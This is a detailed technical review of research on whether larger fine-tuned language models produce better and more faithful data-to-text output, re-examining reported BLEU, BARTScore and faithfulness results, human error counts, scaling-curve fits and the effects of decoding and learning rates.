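The reversals are concentrated in two of the datasets. Each cell below shows the number of times a score fell, across all five metrics. The maximum is five for BART, T5 and Llama 2, and ten for OPT and BLOOM, which have two steps up in size each.

| Family | E2E | ViGGO | WikiTableText | DART | WebNLG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 of 25 |
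| T5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 25 |
| OPT | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 of 50 |
| BLOOM | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 14 of 50 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 25 |
| All families | 14 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 40 of 175 |

WikiTableText and E2E together have 29 of the 40 falls, while WebNLG has none in 35 steps. The breadth of the data does not explain this, because E2E is the narrowest dataset but WikiTableText is broader than WebNLG. The amount of training data does not explain it either, because ViGGO is the smallest of the five and has only seven falls. DART's low count is weaker evidence than it seems, because DART takes part of its data from WebNLG.

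WikiTableText has only one reference per input, which can lower the score of an accurate output, as one of the study's examples shows. The input is a table row on the Jewish population of Malaysia in 1881, which lists 14 men, 9 women, 5 boys and 4 girls, for a total of 32. T5-base gave the year and the total, T5-large gave the year and the numbers of men and women, and Llama 2 13B gave the year and all four groups. Everything the models stated is accurate. The reference includes the total and all four groups but gives the year as 1988, so a model loses points for giving the correct year as well as for each number it omits.

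T5's scores never fell, but they cover only one step up in size, from 223 to 738 million parameters. The training method does not seem to explain why they never fell. Mahapatra and Garain also fully fine-tuned BART, with the same learning rate, and its scores fell in seven of 25 steps, about as often as those of OPT and BLOOM.

### Are the exceptions minor?

Mahapatra and Garain conclude that larger models within a family produce more readable and more informative text, "with only minor discrepancies observed" in readability. They acknowledge that the PARENT results are more mixed. They are right about the overall direction, since rises outnumber falls by three to one across all the metrics and by nearly two to one on PARENT. But scores fall at almost one in four steps up in size, so the exceptions are not rare. They describe the falls in BERTScore and MoverScore as isolated cases and give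 three examples, but their tables contain 13.

They also describe the losses in these cases as minimal. Most are small, but the gains are small too. The average loss is between 60% and 90% of the size of the average gain, depending on the metric, so if the losses are negligible, many of the gains are too.

They also argue that readability consistently improves with size when each model's scores are summed over the five datasets. These sums rise in 12 of the 14 steps up in size, but from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, OPT's summed BLEU falls from 2.050 to 2.040 and its summed METEOR from 1.835 to 1.826. Sums can also hide declines on individual datasets, and an improvement on WebNLG doesn't help someone who wants to describe restaurants. BART's PARENT score, for example, falls on three of the five datasets, yet its sum rises from 2.664 to 2.676 because the gains on DART and WebNLG are larger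 than the losses.

According to each table's caption, all results are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The study used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of spread, to compare each model with the best one in its family. The captions' claim can hardly be true of every cell, because nine of the 12 tied steps are ties for the best score in the family. In those cases, two scores that are equal to three decimal places would have to differ significantly. With the reported sample size of six and an unrounded difference of just under 0.001, that would require a standard deviation below about 0.0008 in each sample. The study does not explain whether the six samples are repeated training runs, parts of the test set or something else, so it is unclear what significance would mean.

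If the captions were right, OPT-13B would be significantly worse than OPT-6.7B on E2E, which would also count against the idea that the exceptions are negligible. The tests compare models only with the best one in their family, so they leave some steps between model sizes untested. On DART, for instance, OPT-13B has the highest BLEU, so no test compares OPT-2.7B with OPT-6.7B.

### Other size comparisons with fine-tuned models

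Earlier work had also suggested that the benefit of size depends on the dataset. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, fine-tuned four sizes of T5 on WebNLG, ToTTo and MultiWoz (dialogues between people and booking assistants). They divided the WebNLG test set into subject areas that appear in the training data ("seen") and those that do not ("unseen"). The slot error rate is the percentage of outputs that leave out at least one value from the input, so lower is better.

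| Test | Small, 60 million | Base, 220 million | Large, 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, BLEU | 52.0 | 55.2 | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| WebNLG seen, BLEU | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| WebNLG unseen, BLEU | 38.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| ToTTo, BLEU | 45.7 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| MultiWoz, BLEU | 34.6 | 35.1 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| MultiWoz, slot error rate | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

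Going from Base to Large on WebNLG adds 1.9 points, the same gain Mahapatra and Garain found four years later with different training settings and a different decoding method. T5-3B, which they did not test, scores 3.1 points below T5-Large, a bigger drop than any BLEU reversal in the 2024 tables. The pattern of no reversals for T5 or on WebNLG therefore does not extend to this larger size. The 3.1-point figure is open to doubt, though, because the drop is only 1.1 points on the seen part and 0.8 on the unseen part, and combining the two should not normally produce a drop so much larger than either.

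Kale and Rastogi concluded that the effect of model size depends largely on the dataset's size and complexity. MultiWoz has 56,800 training examples and little variety, and the smallest model does about as well on it as the largest. On WebNLG, which has 18,100 examples and roughly 200 kinds of relation, the models perform similarly on familiar subjects, but moving from Small to Base adds over 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Model size apparently helps most when a model has to express relations that were not in its training data. This would fit the steady gains on WebNLG in the 2024 study, but not the many reversals on WikiTableText, whose tables cover many subjects.

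On MultiWoz, too, BLEU and completeness don't always improve together. BLEU drops by 0.4 from Base to Large, while the slot error rate improves with each increase in model size. The slot error rate is a rough measure because it relies on exact matches, so a paraphrased value counts as missing.

A much bigger jump in size did not remove the reversals. Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, fine-tuned two versions of Google's PaLM, with 8 and 540 billion parameters, and compared them by ROUGE-L:

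| Dataset | PaLM 8B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| E2E | 52.9 | 52.3 |
| WebNLG, English | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| WebNLG, Russian | 40.9 | 40.5 |
| ToTTo | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Czech restaurants | 45.5 | 45.5 |

A model nearly 68 times larger gained at most 1.7 points and lost slightly on two of the five datasets. The models drew their words at random from the ten most probable candidates, which adds some noise to the scores. Maynez and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models already score about as high as the metrics allow on several of these tasks, and they advise against using such tasks to compare fine-tuned models.

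Later work has been narrower. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) used mT5, a multilingual version of T5, on a small dataset called TATA. The Large model, with 1.2 billion parameters, did no better overall than the Small one. It scored higher only in Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá, which have relatively little text for a model to learn from. Gehrmann and colleagues had earlier found that a version with 13 billion parameters did much better than Small on the same dataset. One possible explanation is double descent, in which performance worsens up to some model size and then improves again. Another is that the Large model overfitted, learning the few training examples too closely. Neither has been tested, for lack of computing power. Priyanka and colleagues studied current models, which people more often prompt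 than fine-tune, and found little gain from GPT-5 mini to the full GPT-5.

### What human annotators found

Mahapatra and Garain left out human evaluation, citing annotators' biases and differences in knowledge. In two studies from 2022, people counted the errors made by T5 models of different sizes. Both studies found cases where the larger model made fewer errors but had a lower BLEU score.

Yin and Wan (2022), in *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?*, compared T5-small and T5-base on four datasets. One of them was WikiBio, which pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with their opening sentences. Annotators who did not know which model had written a text marked its errors and rated each one minor, major or critical, with weights of 1, 3 and 7. The score is

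100 × (1 − Σ weight × words in error / total words)

so one major error of two words in 100 words of output costs six points. An omission counts as one word. Two people checked each text, with 80 inputs per dataset.

| Dataset | BLEU, small | BLEU, base | Human score, small | Human score, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 62.88 | 59.96 | 86.04 | 96.36 |
| WikiBio | 49.45 | 49.12 | 86.28 | 91.38 |
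| WebNLG | 55.66 | 59.48 | 93.92 | 94.10 |
| ToTTo | 45.35 | 48.91 | 85.44 | 88.59 |

The larger model has a higher human score on all four datasets, averaging 92.61 against 87.92, but a lower BLEU score on two of them. The two measures conflict most clearly on E2E, where BLEU drops by nearly three points while the human score rises by ten. The penalty for omitted facts fell from 5.06 to 1.11, and the penalty for distorted facts from 5.18 to 1.60. On WebNLG, BLEU rises by almost four points but the human score barely changes. With 80 inputs per dataset, the smaller differences in human score are uncertain, but a ten-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

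Yin and Wan also found that BLEU correlated at 0.61 with their accuracy score but only 0.08 with fluency. Sedoc and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with BLEU agreeing better with fluency. The models in Yin and Wan's 2022 study made very few fluency errors, which left little variation for any metric to detect. Still, their result suggests that a higher BLEU score may not mean more readable text.

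In *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2022) marked wrong words, names, numbers, dates and other errors in outputs for 754 tables about politics. T5-small made 162 errors, T5-base 124 and T5-large 103. On the same outputs, T5-large scored below T5-base on five of six automatic metrics, including BLEU (49.6 against 49.9) and PARENT (57.4 against 57.8). It scored higher only on BLEURT, the metric trained on human ratings. Over the full validation set of 7,700 tables, T5-large scored below T5-base on all six metrics, with a BLEU of 44.7 against 46.2.

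The error totals exclude omissions, which Sundararajan and colleagues found too hard to mark objectively. The number of outputs with omissions but no other error did not fall steadily as the models got larger. It was 218 for T5-small, 240 for T5-base and 232 for T5-large. One of the researchers did nearly all the marking. A second annotator checked about a tenth of the outputs and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

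Their BLEU scores also conflict with those of Kale and Rastogi. From T5 Base to T5 Large, their scores fell by 1.5 points, whereas Kale and Rastogi's rose by 0.4 on the same validation set. The difference must come from how the models were trained, how they produced their outputs or how the researchers computed the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues took their three models' outputs from a public benchmark and did not know the training settings.

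They also trained their own T5-base model, which made 139 errors, 15 more than the benchmark's T5-base. The benchmark's Base and Large models differed by 21 errors. Two models of the same size can therefore differ almost as much as models of neighbouring sizes, so part of T5-large's apparent advantage could come from its training.

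## Faithfulness scores and model size

In the two studies from 2022, annotators found fewer errors in the texts of larger T5 models. The results from automatic faithfulness scores are less settled, and three papers from one group at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata seem to contradict each other. In July 2024, Mahapatra and Garain concluded that larger models may be less faithful. In November they concluded that size generally helps. In February 2025, with Soumyajit Roy, they reported that errors decline as models grow, but only up to about 3 or 4 billion parameters.

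### Opposite results from the same twelve models

The July result comes from BARTScore, the average probability that the language model BART assigns to the output's tokens, given the flattened input data. In Mahapatra and Garain's table, the larger model scores lower at 21 of the 35 size steps, higher at 10 and the same at 4. OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 account for 18 of the 21 decreases.

The five similarity metrics gave quite different results from BARTScore on the same outputs. Among series with three model sizes, BARTScore fell at both increases in size in four of ten, while the similarity metrics did so in only one of 50. On WebNLG, BARTScore fell at five of the seven increases in size, and no similarity score fell at any of them. For instance, when Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its BLEU on WebNLG rose from 0.532 to 0.563 while its BARTScore slipped from 0.106 to 0.105.

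Ten of the 21 drops in score are only 0.001, the smallest difference the table can show. The largest is 0.006, for BLOOM on E2E (from 0.089 to 0.083). All the scores lie between 0.040 and 0.106, so a difference of 0.001 is about 1 to 2.5% of a score.

Mahapatra and Garain concluded from this that more parameters "will not be helpful" for faithfulness, and they advised using families of smaller models for safety-critical work such as medical reports. They also wrote that OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 get worse with size on all five datasets, but in their table Llama 2 improves on DART, and the largest OPT model scores the same there as the smallest. BARTScore also gives higher scores to predictable wording, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more false statements.

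For the November study, Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned the same twelve models again and scored them with four other metrics. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore use trained models to judge whether one text supports another, NEOverlap compares named entities, and QAFactEval asks and answers questions. The direction reversed:

| Metric | Rises | Ties | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore (July) | 10 | 4 | 21 |
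| SummaC-Conv (November) | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| NEOverlap (November) | 28 | 2 | 5 |
| AlignScore (November) | 28 | 0 | 7 |
| QAFactEval (November) | 32 | 0 | 3 |

The four November metrics have 20 falls in 140 steps, or 14%, against 60% for BARTScore. The families also behave differently:

| Family | Falls in BARTScore | Falls in the four November metrics |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 2 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| T5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
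| OPT | 7 of 10 | 9 of 40 |
| BLOOM | 7 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 20 |

Nineteen of the 20 November falls occur at steps that start from a model of at least 2.7 billion parameters. There are 80 such steps, so the larger model scores lower at about one in four of them. Only one of the 60 steps that start from a smaller model is a fall. The metrics often disagree about which steps are falls. When OPT grows from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters, three of the four scores drop on both E2E and WikiTableText, but QAFactEval rises on both.

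The reversals also differ between studies. The 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model had the best BLEU in its family on E2E and WikiTableText in the July study, but the worst SummaC-Conv and NEOverlap scores on the same datasets in the November study. A reversal in one table is therefore poor evidence that a particular model is strong or weak for its family.

### What the average rate of change leaves out

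Mahapatra and Garain didn't count steps in November. They based their conclusion about size on a single number for each series, the average rate of change (AROC):

AROC = log(f(M₂) / f(M₁)) / log(m₂ / m₁)

M₁ and M₂ are the smallest and largest models in the family, f is the faithfulness score, and m₁ and m₂ are the parameter counts. A positive AROC means that the largest model scores higher than the smallest. On WebNLG, BART's AlignScore rises from 0.3869 at 0.14 billion parameters to 0.6551 at 0.41 billion, which gives an AROC of 0.49. AROC is an exponent, so at that rate each doubling of size multiplies the score by 2^0.49, or about 1.4.

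The AROC formula ignores every model between the smallest and the largest. OPT's NEOverlap scores on E2E, from smallest model to largest, are 0.8323, 0.8142 and 0.8431. The AROC is about +0.008, a slight improvement, even though the middle model scored lower than the smallest. OPT and BLOOM, the two families with a middle size, have 40 series across the four metrics. Thirteen of these contain at least one reversal, and nine of the thirteen still have a positive AROC.

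The largest model beats the smallest in 90 of 100 series. This supports the claim that size generally helps, at least when choosing between the largest and smallest models. Six of the ten exceptions are in Llama 2 and four in OPT. Mahapatra and Garain suggest that Llama 2's weak results may come from the logarithmic scale, on which small families show larger relative gains. The scale could make an improvement look smaller, but it cannot turn it into a decline. In the six Llama 2 series, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smallest model, though sometimes by a trivial amount, such as 0.8191 against 0.8192 for AlignScore on DART.

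A more likely reason for the contrast is the difference in model size between the families. BART's two models have 0.14 and 0.41 billion parameters, while Llama 2's have 7 and 13 billion. If faithfulness improves quickly among small models and slowly among large ones, Llama 2 will have a low AROC however well it is designed.

### Human ratings of six of the models

Unlike the July study, the November study also included human ratings. Three graduate students from different disciplines judged texts by the smallest and largest T5, OPT and Llama 2 models on three datasets, with 20 texts per model and dataset. They marked whether each text contained facts that were wrong or irrelevant given the input data, and the majority answer counted. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). The table shows the percentage of texts with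 such facts for the smaller model, then the larger one, so lower is better.

| Family | E2E | DART | WikiTableText |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 23 → 15 | 32 → 22 | 37 → 32 |
| OPT | 19 → 16 | 25 → 22 | 18 → 14 |
| Llama 2 | 12 → 12 | 15 → 17 | 21 → 17 |

The larger model scores higher in seven of the nine comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in one. If size made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the larger model would win at least seven of the eight untied comparisons about 4% of the time.

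With 20 texts and a majority vote on each, every percentage should be a multiple of 5, but 15 of the 18 are not. Counting the three students' answers separately would give 60 answers per cell, which couldn't produce 14% or 19% either. Mahapatra and Garain do not describe any other calculation that would explain these figures.

Even if the differences are real, most are very small. One text in 20 is five percentage points, and only the three T5 comparisons show a gap that large. OPT's gains of three or four points amount to less than one text each. The ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that T5-large is more faithful than T5-base, which agrees with the error counts from 2022. They provide little evidence about whether a model with 13 billion parameters is more faithful than one with 3 or 7 billion.

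### Where the improvement levels off

Two or three sizes per family are too few to show the shape of a trend. *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) covers 19 models from three families: eight Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, six OPT models from about 130 million to 13 billion, and five BLOOM models from 560 million to 7 billion. Pythia is well suited to studying the effect of size because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers fine-tuned every model with QLoRA on each of the five datasets. They defined inconsistency as 1 − z, where z is a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The scores came from AlignScore, QAFactEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval, a model trained to rate several qualities of a text.

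They then fitted two curves to each family's results:

- exponential: inconsistency = Ce^(βx) + D
- power law: inconsistency = Ax^α + B

Here x is the parameter count in billions, and the other letters are constants to estimate. When β is negative, the exponential curve falls towards D, and no model in the family, however large, would get below it. "Scales exponentially" in the title refers to this decline, not to errors multiplying as models grow.

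The two curves treat added size differently. Under a power law with a negative exponent, each doubling of the parameter count removes the same fraction of the inconsistency above the floor. Under the exponential, each fixed number of added parameters does so. Where the fits were reasonably tight, Mahapatra and colleagues found β between −1.8 and −0.6, which means that between 0.4 and 1.2 billion extra parameters halve what remains. The share of the drop still to come at size x is e^(βx):

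| Parameters | Share left, β = −0.6 | Share left, β = −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 55% | 17% |
| 4 billion | 9% | 0.07% |
| 13 billion | 0.04% | less than one part in ten billion |

With either value, at least nine tenths of the possible improvement has happened by 4 billion parameters, so growing from 4 to 13 billion would improve the score very little. This fits the November pattern, in which nearly all the falls in score start from models of at least 2.7 billion parameters. Once a curve is nearly flat, small random differences determine which of two models scores higher.

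However, the November scores do not flatten quite so completely. Forty of their steps start from models of 6.7 or 7 billion parameters, where the exponential predicts almost no change, and so about as many falls as rises. The scores rise in 30 of these steps, fall in 9 and tie in one. The 40 steps come from only ten pairs of models, so the evidence is limited, but some of the gains are substantial. OPT's inconsistency on ViGGO, measured by AlignScore, goes from 0.456 to 0.396 to 0.364. The second drop is more than half the size of the first, while the exponential predicts about a tenth, even with β at −0.6, the slowest rate in the range. In the February study, the power law also described AlignScore's results for OPT on ViGGO better. Improvement may therefore continue past 4 billion parameters on some tasks, though more slowly.

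### How secure the fitted curves are

Mahapatra and colleagues tested the curves in three stages. They left out some models and measured how well each curve predicted those models' results, checked whether each curve described the data better than a constant average, and then compared the two curves. The exponential did better in most of the comparisons where both curves had passed the second stage.

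The main weakness is the small number of points in each fit. Each curve has three constants, but the fits use only eight points for Pythia, six for OPT and five for BLOOM. The last stage, Vuong's test, relies on an approximation that holds for large samples, so with five to eight models, a result that meets its strict significance level of 0.005 is weaker evidence than it appears.

The problem is clearest for BLOOM, where both curves passed the second stage in only five of the 20 combinations of metric and dataset. On E2E, neither curve passed with any of the four metrics. Mahapatra and colleagues treat these failures as outliers caused by the small number of BLOOM models. Another possible reason is that the smallest BLOOM model already has 560 million parameters. With β at −1.8, nearly two thirds of the drop would have happened below that size, leaving less of a trend to detect.

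Some of the curves that passed were also unstable. For OPT on WikiTableText with AlignScore, the exponential's average prediction loss on left-out models was 2,820. Inconsistency cannot exceed 1, so at least one prediction must have missed by thousands. The curve still passed the second stage and won the third, so a curve can fit the models used to build it and still be useless for predicting another model's score.

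Later that year, Mahapatra and colleagues extended their work in a journal article, *Exponential Scaling of Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation with Fine-Tuned LLMs*, adding three more model families and a human evaluation. They also tried full fine-tuning and prefix-tuning, which learns a few vectors to place before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They again preferred the exponential, and found the same shape when they varied training compute or the amount of fine-tuning data. The wider range of methods makes it less likely that the decline is a side effect of QLoRA, but it doesn't establish how flat the curve is above 4 billion parameters.

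### Decoding can change the direction of the trend

The February results described so far come from nucleus sampling. Mahapatra and colleagues also generated texts with top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of candidates (640 here), and with greedy decoding and beam search, which involve no randomness. Inconsistency generally fell as models grew under both kinds of sampling, but it rose with size on E2E and ViGGO under greedy decoding and beam search.

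Most of the evidence for the exception comes from one model family on one dataset, OPT on E2E. The researchers single it out as behaving unusually in all eight combinations of two decoding methods and four metrics. They name BLOOM on E2E in four combinations, OPT on ViGGO in one, and Pythia in none.

Mahapatra and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Greedy decoding and beam search favour the most probable wording, so they may reproduce mistakes that the model learned from its training data. Larger models may also overfit because E2E and ViGGO each cover a single narrow subject.

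Sampling could also produce part of the usual improvement with size. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and at each one a small model assigns 2% of its probability to wrong tokens, while a larger model assigns them 1%. If the sampler can draw those tokens, about 33% of the small model's texts will contain an error, against 18% of the larger model's. If the right token is always the most probable one, greedy decoding will avoid all these errors, and the two models will look equally faithful. A trend found with sampling may therefore disappear when the same models use greedy decoding. This would explain why a gain disappears but not why scores decline with size, which needs another cause, such as learned mistakes.

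In summarization, changing how a model decodes can improve faithfulness more than using a larger model. In *PrefixNLI* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model checks whether the source supports the unfinished summary and steers the generator as it writes. On XSum, a dataset of news summaries, this raised the faithfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter generator by 6.2 points. The pair scored 0.9 points higher than a plain 8-billion-parameter model, with half as many parameters in total. Generation took up to 2.9 times as long with the smallest generator and 1.4 times as long with the largest. The ROUGE score on XSum fell slightly, probably because the dataset's reference summaries often contain claims that the article does not support.

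### Why the July and November results differ

Mahapatra and Garain do not discuss BARTScore or their July result in the November paper. Mahapatra and Garain (2025), in *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation*, the later journal version, again concluded that size generally helps. The two designs differ in several ways at once:

| | July 2024 | November 2024 |
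|---|---|---|
| Metric | BARTScore | SummaC-Conv, NEOverlap, AlignScore, QAFactEval |
| Output compared with | input data | reference text, or sometimes input data |
| Decoding | beam search with five candidates | nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 |
| Training of T5 and BART | full fine-tuning | QLoRA |
| Training of OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 | QLoRA | QLoRA |

The decoding method is a good candidate explanation for OPT's decline on E2E. In the July results, which used beam search, OPT's BARTScore fell from 0.057 to 0.053 to 0.050 as model size increased. In the February results, four other metrics also showed OPT becoming less faithful with size on E2E under beam search, but the trend was normal under sampling. The decline in July therefore need not come from a peculiarity of BARTScore.

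Decoding explains less of the disagreement between the two studies on WikiTableText and WebNLG. OPT's BARTScore fell with model size on both datasets in the July study, but Mahapatra and colleagues report no such drop with beam search in February. Both studies trained OPT with QLoRA, so the metric is a more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the February curves start at about 130 million parameters and mostly reflect gains among models smaller than any OPT model in the July study.

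There are other reasons to doubt the metric. The November metrics mostly compared outputs with the reference texts, so their scores may have risen because larger models write more like the annotators. Most of the July similarity scores rose too. The human ratings, which did use the input data, also agreed poorly with BARTScore. On WikiTableText, T5 had higher BARTScores (0.072 for both models) than OPT (0.065 to 0.068) and Llama 2 (0.061 and 0.062), but the students found wrong or irrelevant facts in 32 to 37% of T5's texts and in only 14 to 21% of those from the other two families. However, the students were judging new outputs, and T5's training had changed.

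That change in training is a third possible cause for T5 and BART. These families had three falls in ten BARTScore steps and none in 40 steps in November. QLoRA trains so few weights that it may limit a model of 139 million parameters more than one of 406 million, which would widen the gap between them. No one has tested this on the same outputs and metrics, so the disagreement has no single proven cause.

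The easiest test would need no new training if the outputs still exist. Researchers could score the July texts with the four November metrics and the November texts with BARTScore, comparing each text once with the input data and once with the reference. If BARTScore still fell with size on the November texts while the other metrics rose on the July texts, the choice of metric would explain the opposite trends. If each set of texts kept its own trend under every metric, the explanation would be decoding or training.

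Separating those two would take a fuller experiment. For each of the twelve models and five datasets, researchers would generate texts from the same fine-tuned weights with both beam search and nucleus sampling. They would train T5 and BART with both full fine-tuning and QLoRA, and repeat every training run several times to measure how much scores vary by chance. People would then check a sample of far more than 20 texts per model against the input data, because 20 are too few to detect a true difference of five percentage points.

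## Why a larger model can score lower

When a larger model scores lower than a smaller one from the same family, the cause must affect the two models unequally. Decoding can do this, as OPT's results on E2E suggest. So can chance, because training the same model twice gives two different scores. Other possible causes are the fine-tuning settings, the datasets, the length of the outputs and the models' pretraining.

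### Fine-tuning settings

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model learns less than it could, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. In July 2024 Mahapatra and Garain used a rate of 0.0001, three epochs and four-bit weights for every OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 model. If the best settings depend on model size, some of these models scored lower than they would have with settings chosen for their size.

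A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly lower a model's score. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B after LoRA training at six learning rates. Accuracy peaked at 77.6% near 0.0002, but was 66.2% at 0.00005 and 61.1% at 0.0005.

Recent studies disagree on how the best learning rate changes with model size. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared about 1,000 training runs on Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 at every size, and using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case separately. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) studied 14 Llama and Qwen models and instead fitted a learning rate that varies with a model's width, the number of values that represent each token. How it varies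 with width differs between the two families. For full fine-tuning, the theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to width.

Mahapatra and Garain's learning rate of 0.0001 is half the best rate for Llama 2 7B in *One Rate Is Not Enough* and a tenth of the one O'Neill and colleagues found. If the best rate for larger models is the same or lower, a shared rate that is too low should hurt small models at least as much as large ones, so it should not make a larger model score lower than a smaller one. Rates that are too high hurt large models first, but in O'Neill and colleagues' runs that happened at 0.003, 30 times Mahapatra and Garain's rate. The comparison is rough, because LoRA set-ups scale their corrections differently and these sweeps did not include OPT or BLOOM, the families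 with 29 of the 40 falls in the similarity scores.

The number of epochs is no better an explanation. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples and found that loss on unseen examples was lowest at about two epochs, after which the models began to overfit. Three epochs may therefore be slightly too many, but their 1.7-billion-parameter model overfitted more than the 8-billion-parameter ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did find that larger models do best with fewer epochs, but it studied models trained from scratch on a limited supply of text.

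A larger model can score lower even without four-bit compression. BLEU falls at 2 of 10 size steps in BART and T5, which Mahapatra and Garain trained at 16 bits, and at 6 of 25 in the three four-bit families. The rounding errors that four-bit weights add could still harm one size more than another.

With well-chosen settings, the lowest loss that O'Neill and colleagues' models reached fell at all 28 increases in size, seven on each of four datasets. However, their training texts contained unusually few errors or contradictions, because a model drafted each text and revised it until it passed an evaluation designed with the customer. Either the better settings or the cleaner texts could explain why loss never rose with size. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a higher BLEU score.

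*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) shows how to test the settings. It trained Gemma 3 1B with several variants of LoRA at many learning rates, averaging three runs per rate. All the variants peaked at about 37%, although one needed a rate less than a tenth of plain LoRA's. The same sweep on E2E, with OPT at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, would show whether the larger model still scores lower at its own best rate. Repeating the sweep with 16-bit weights would isolate the effect of compression.

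### Narrow data

A small model may already score close to the maximum on an easy dataset, leaving a larger one little room to improve. E2E's inputs contain only 125 distinct tokens, and models train on tens of thousands of examples that combine them. T5-base scores a BLEU of 0.398 on E2E, and Llama 2 13B, with 58 times as many parameters, scores 0.408. The gap is wider on WebNLG, where they score 0.527 and 0.563.

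Limited room for improvement explains small gains better than it explains losses. Near a ceiling, two models should score about the same, so the larger one could score lower by chance. That could account for BLOOM's drop of 0.001 on E2E, but not for OPT's drop of 0.022 at its largest size. Llama 2 7B scored 0.419, so OPT still had at least 0.05 left to gain.

The other datasets don't fit well either. ViGGO is also narrow, but BLEU never falls on it, and BLEU falls as often on the much broader WikiTableText as on E2E.

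The number of training examples may matter as much as the breadth of the subject. E2E has more than five times as many pairs as ViGGO. In the November study, Mahapatra and Garain found that BART-large beat OPT-13B on E2E by AlignScore, 0.766 to 0.700, but scored far lower on ViGGO, 0.354 to 0.636. They attribute the smaller model families' success to datasets that are large and have a limited vocabulary. With enough examples of a simple task, fine-tuning could give a small model the abilities that a larger one already has.

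O'Neill and colleagues' results count against this idea, at least for bigger models. When they tripled the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the loss dropped by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another. It dropped by nearly the same fraction at every size, so the smaller models did not catch up. However, even the smallest of these models is about ten times the size of BART-large.

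Training each model family on 500, 5,000 and all of E2E's examples would show whether headroom is the cause. If it is, the larger model should lead clearly after 500 examples and lose its lead as the data grow. If the larger model trails even after 500 examples, it must have some other problem.

### Source-reference divergence

Another possible cause is that the reference and the input don't always contain the same facts. Mahapatra and Garain reproduce an E2E input that describes The Vaults as a family-friendly French pub in the city centre. The human-written reference adds that it is near Raja Cuisine.

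Such mismatches can distort the scoring, as the example of Austria's "official" language showed. They can also teach a model during training to add unsupported details. A larger model might learn this habit more thoroughly, and its lower score would then reflect worse text.

The pattern across datasets gives this explanation some support. E2E and WikiTableText, whose annotators could leave out facts, account for 29 of the 40 drops in similarity scores, while ViGGO, whose references had to include every attribute, accounts for seven. But five datasets is a small sample, and E2E's inputs had already been cleaned, although the cleaning evidently missed The Vaults.

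In July 2024 Mahapatra and Garain measured divergence by the words that the input s and the reference r share:

div(s, r) = 1 − |U(s) ∩ U(r)| / |U(s) ∪ U(r)|

U(s) and U(r) are the sets of distinct words in the two texts. The score is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. In November they switched to the longest common subsequence (LCS), the same series of words that ROUGE-L looks for:

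div(s, r) = 1 − LCS(s, r) / max(|s|, |r|)

Here |s| and |r| are the lengths of the texts in words. For the triple (Austria, language, Austrian German), the two formulas give these values:

| Reference | Adds a fact? | Shared words | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language of Austria is Austrian German | no | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| The official language of Austria is Austrian German | yes, "official" | 0.50 | 0.63 |
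| People in Austria speak Austrian German | no | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The faithful paraphrase in the last row diverges more than the sentence with the invented fact when divergence is measured by shared words, but it diverges least when measured by common subsequence. Both formulas depend on wording and length as well as facts, and they can put the same example in different groups.

The two studies also compared different models:

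| | July 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence groups | three | five |
| Models compared for size | T5-base with BLOOM-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | smallest and largest T5, OPT and Llama 2 |
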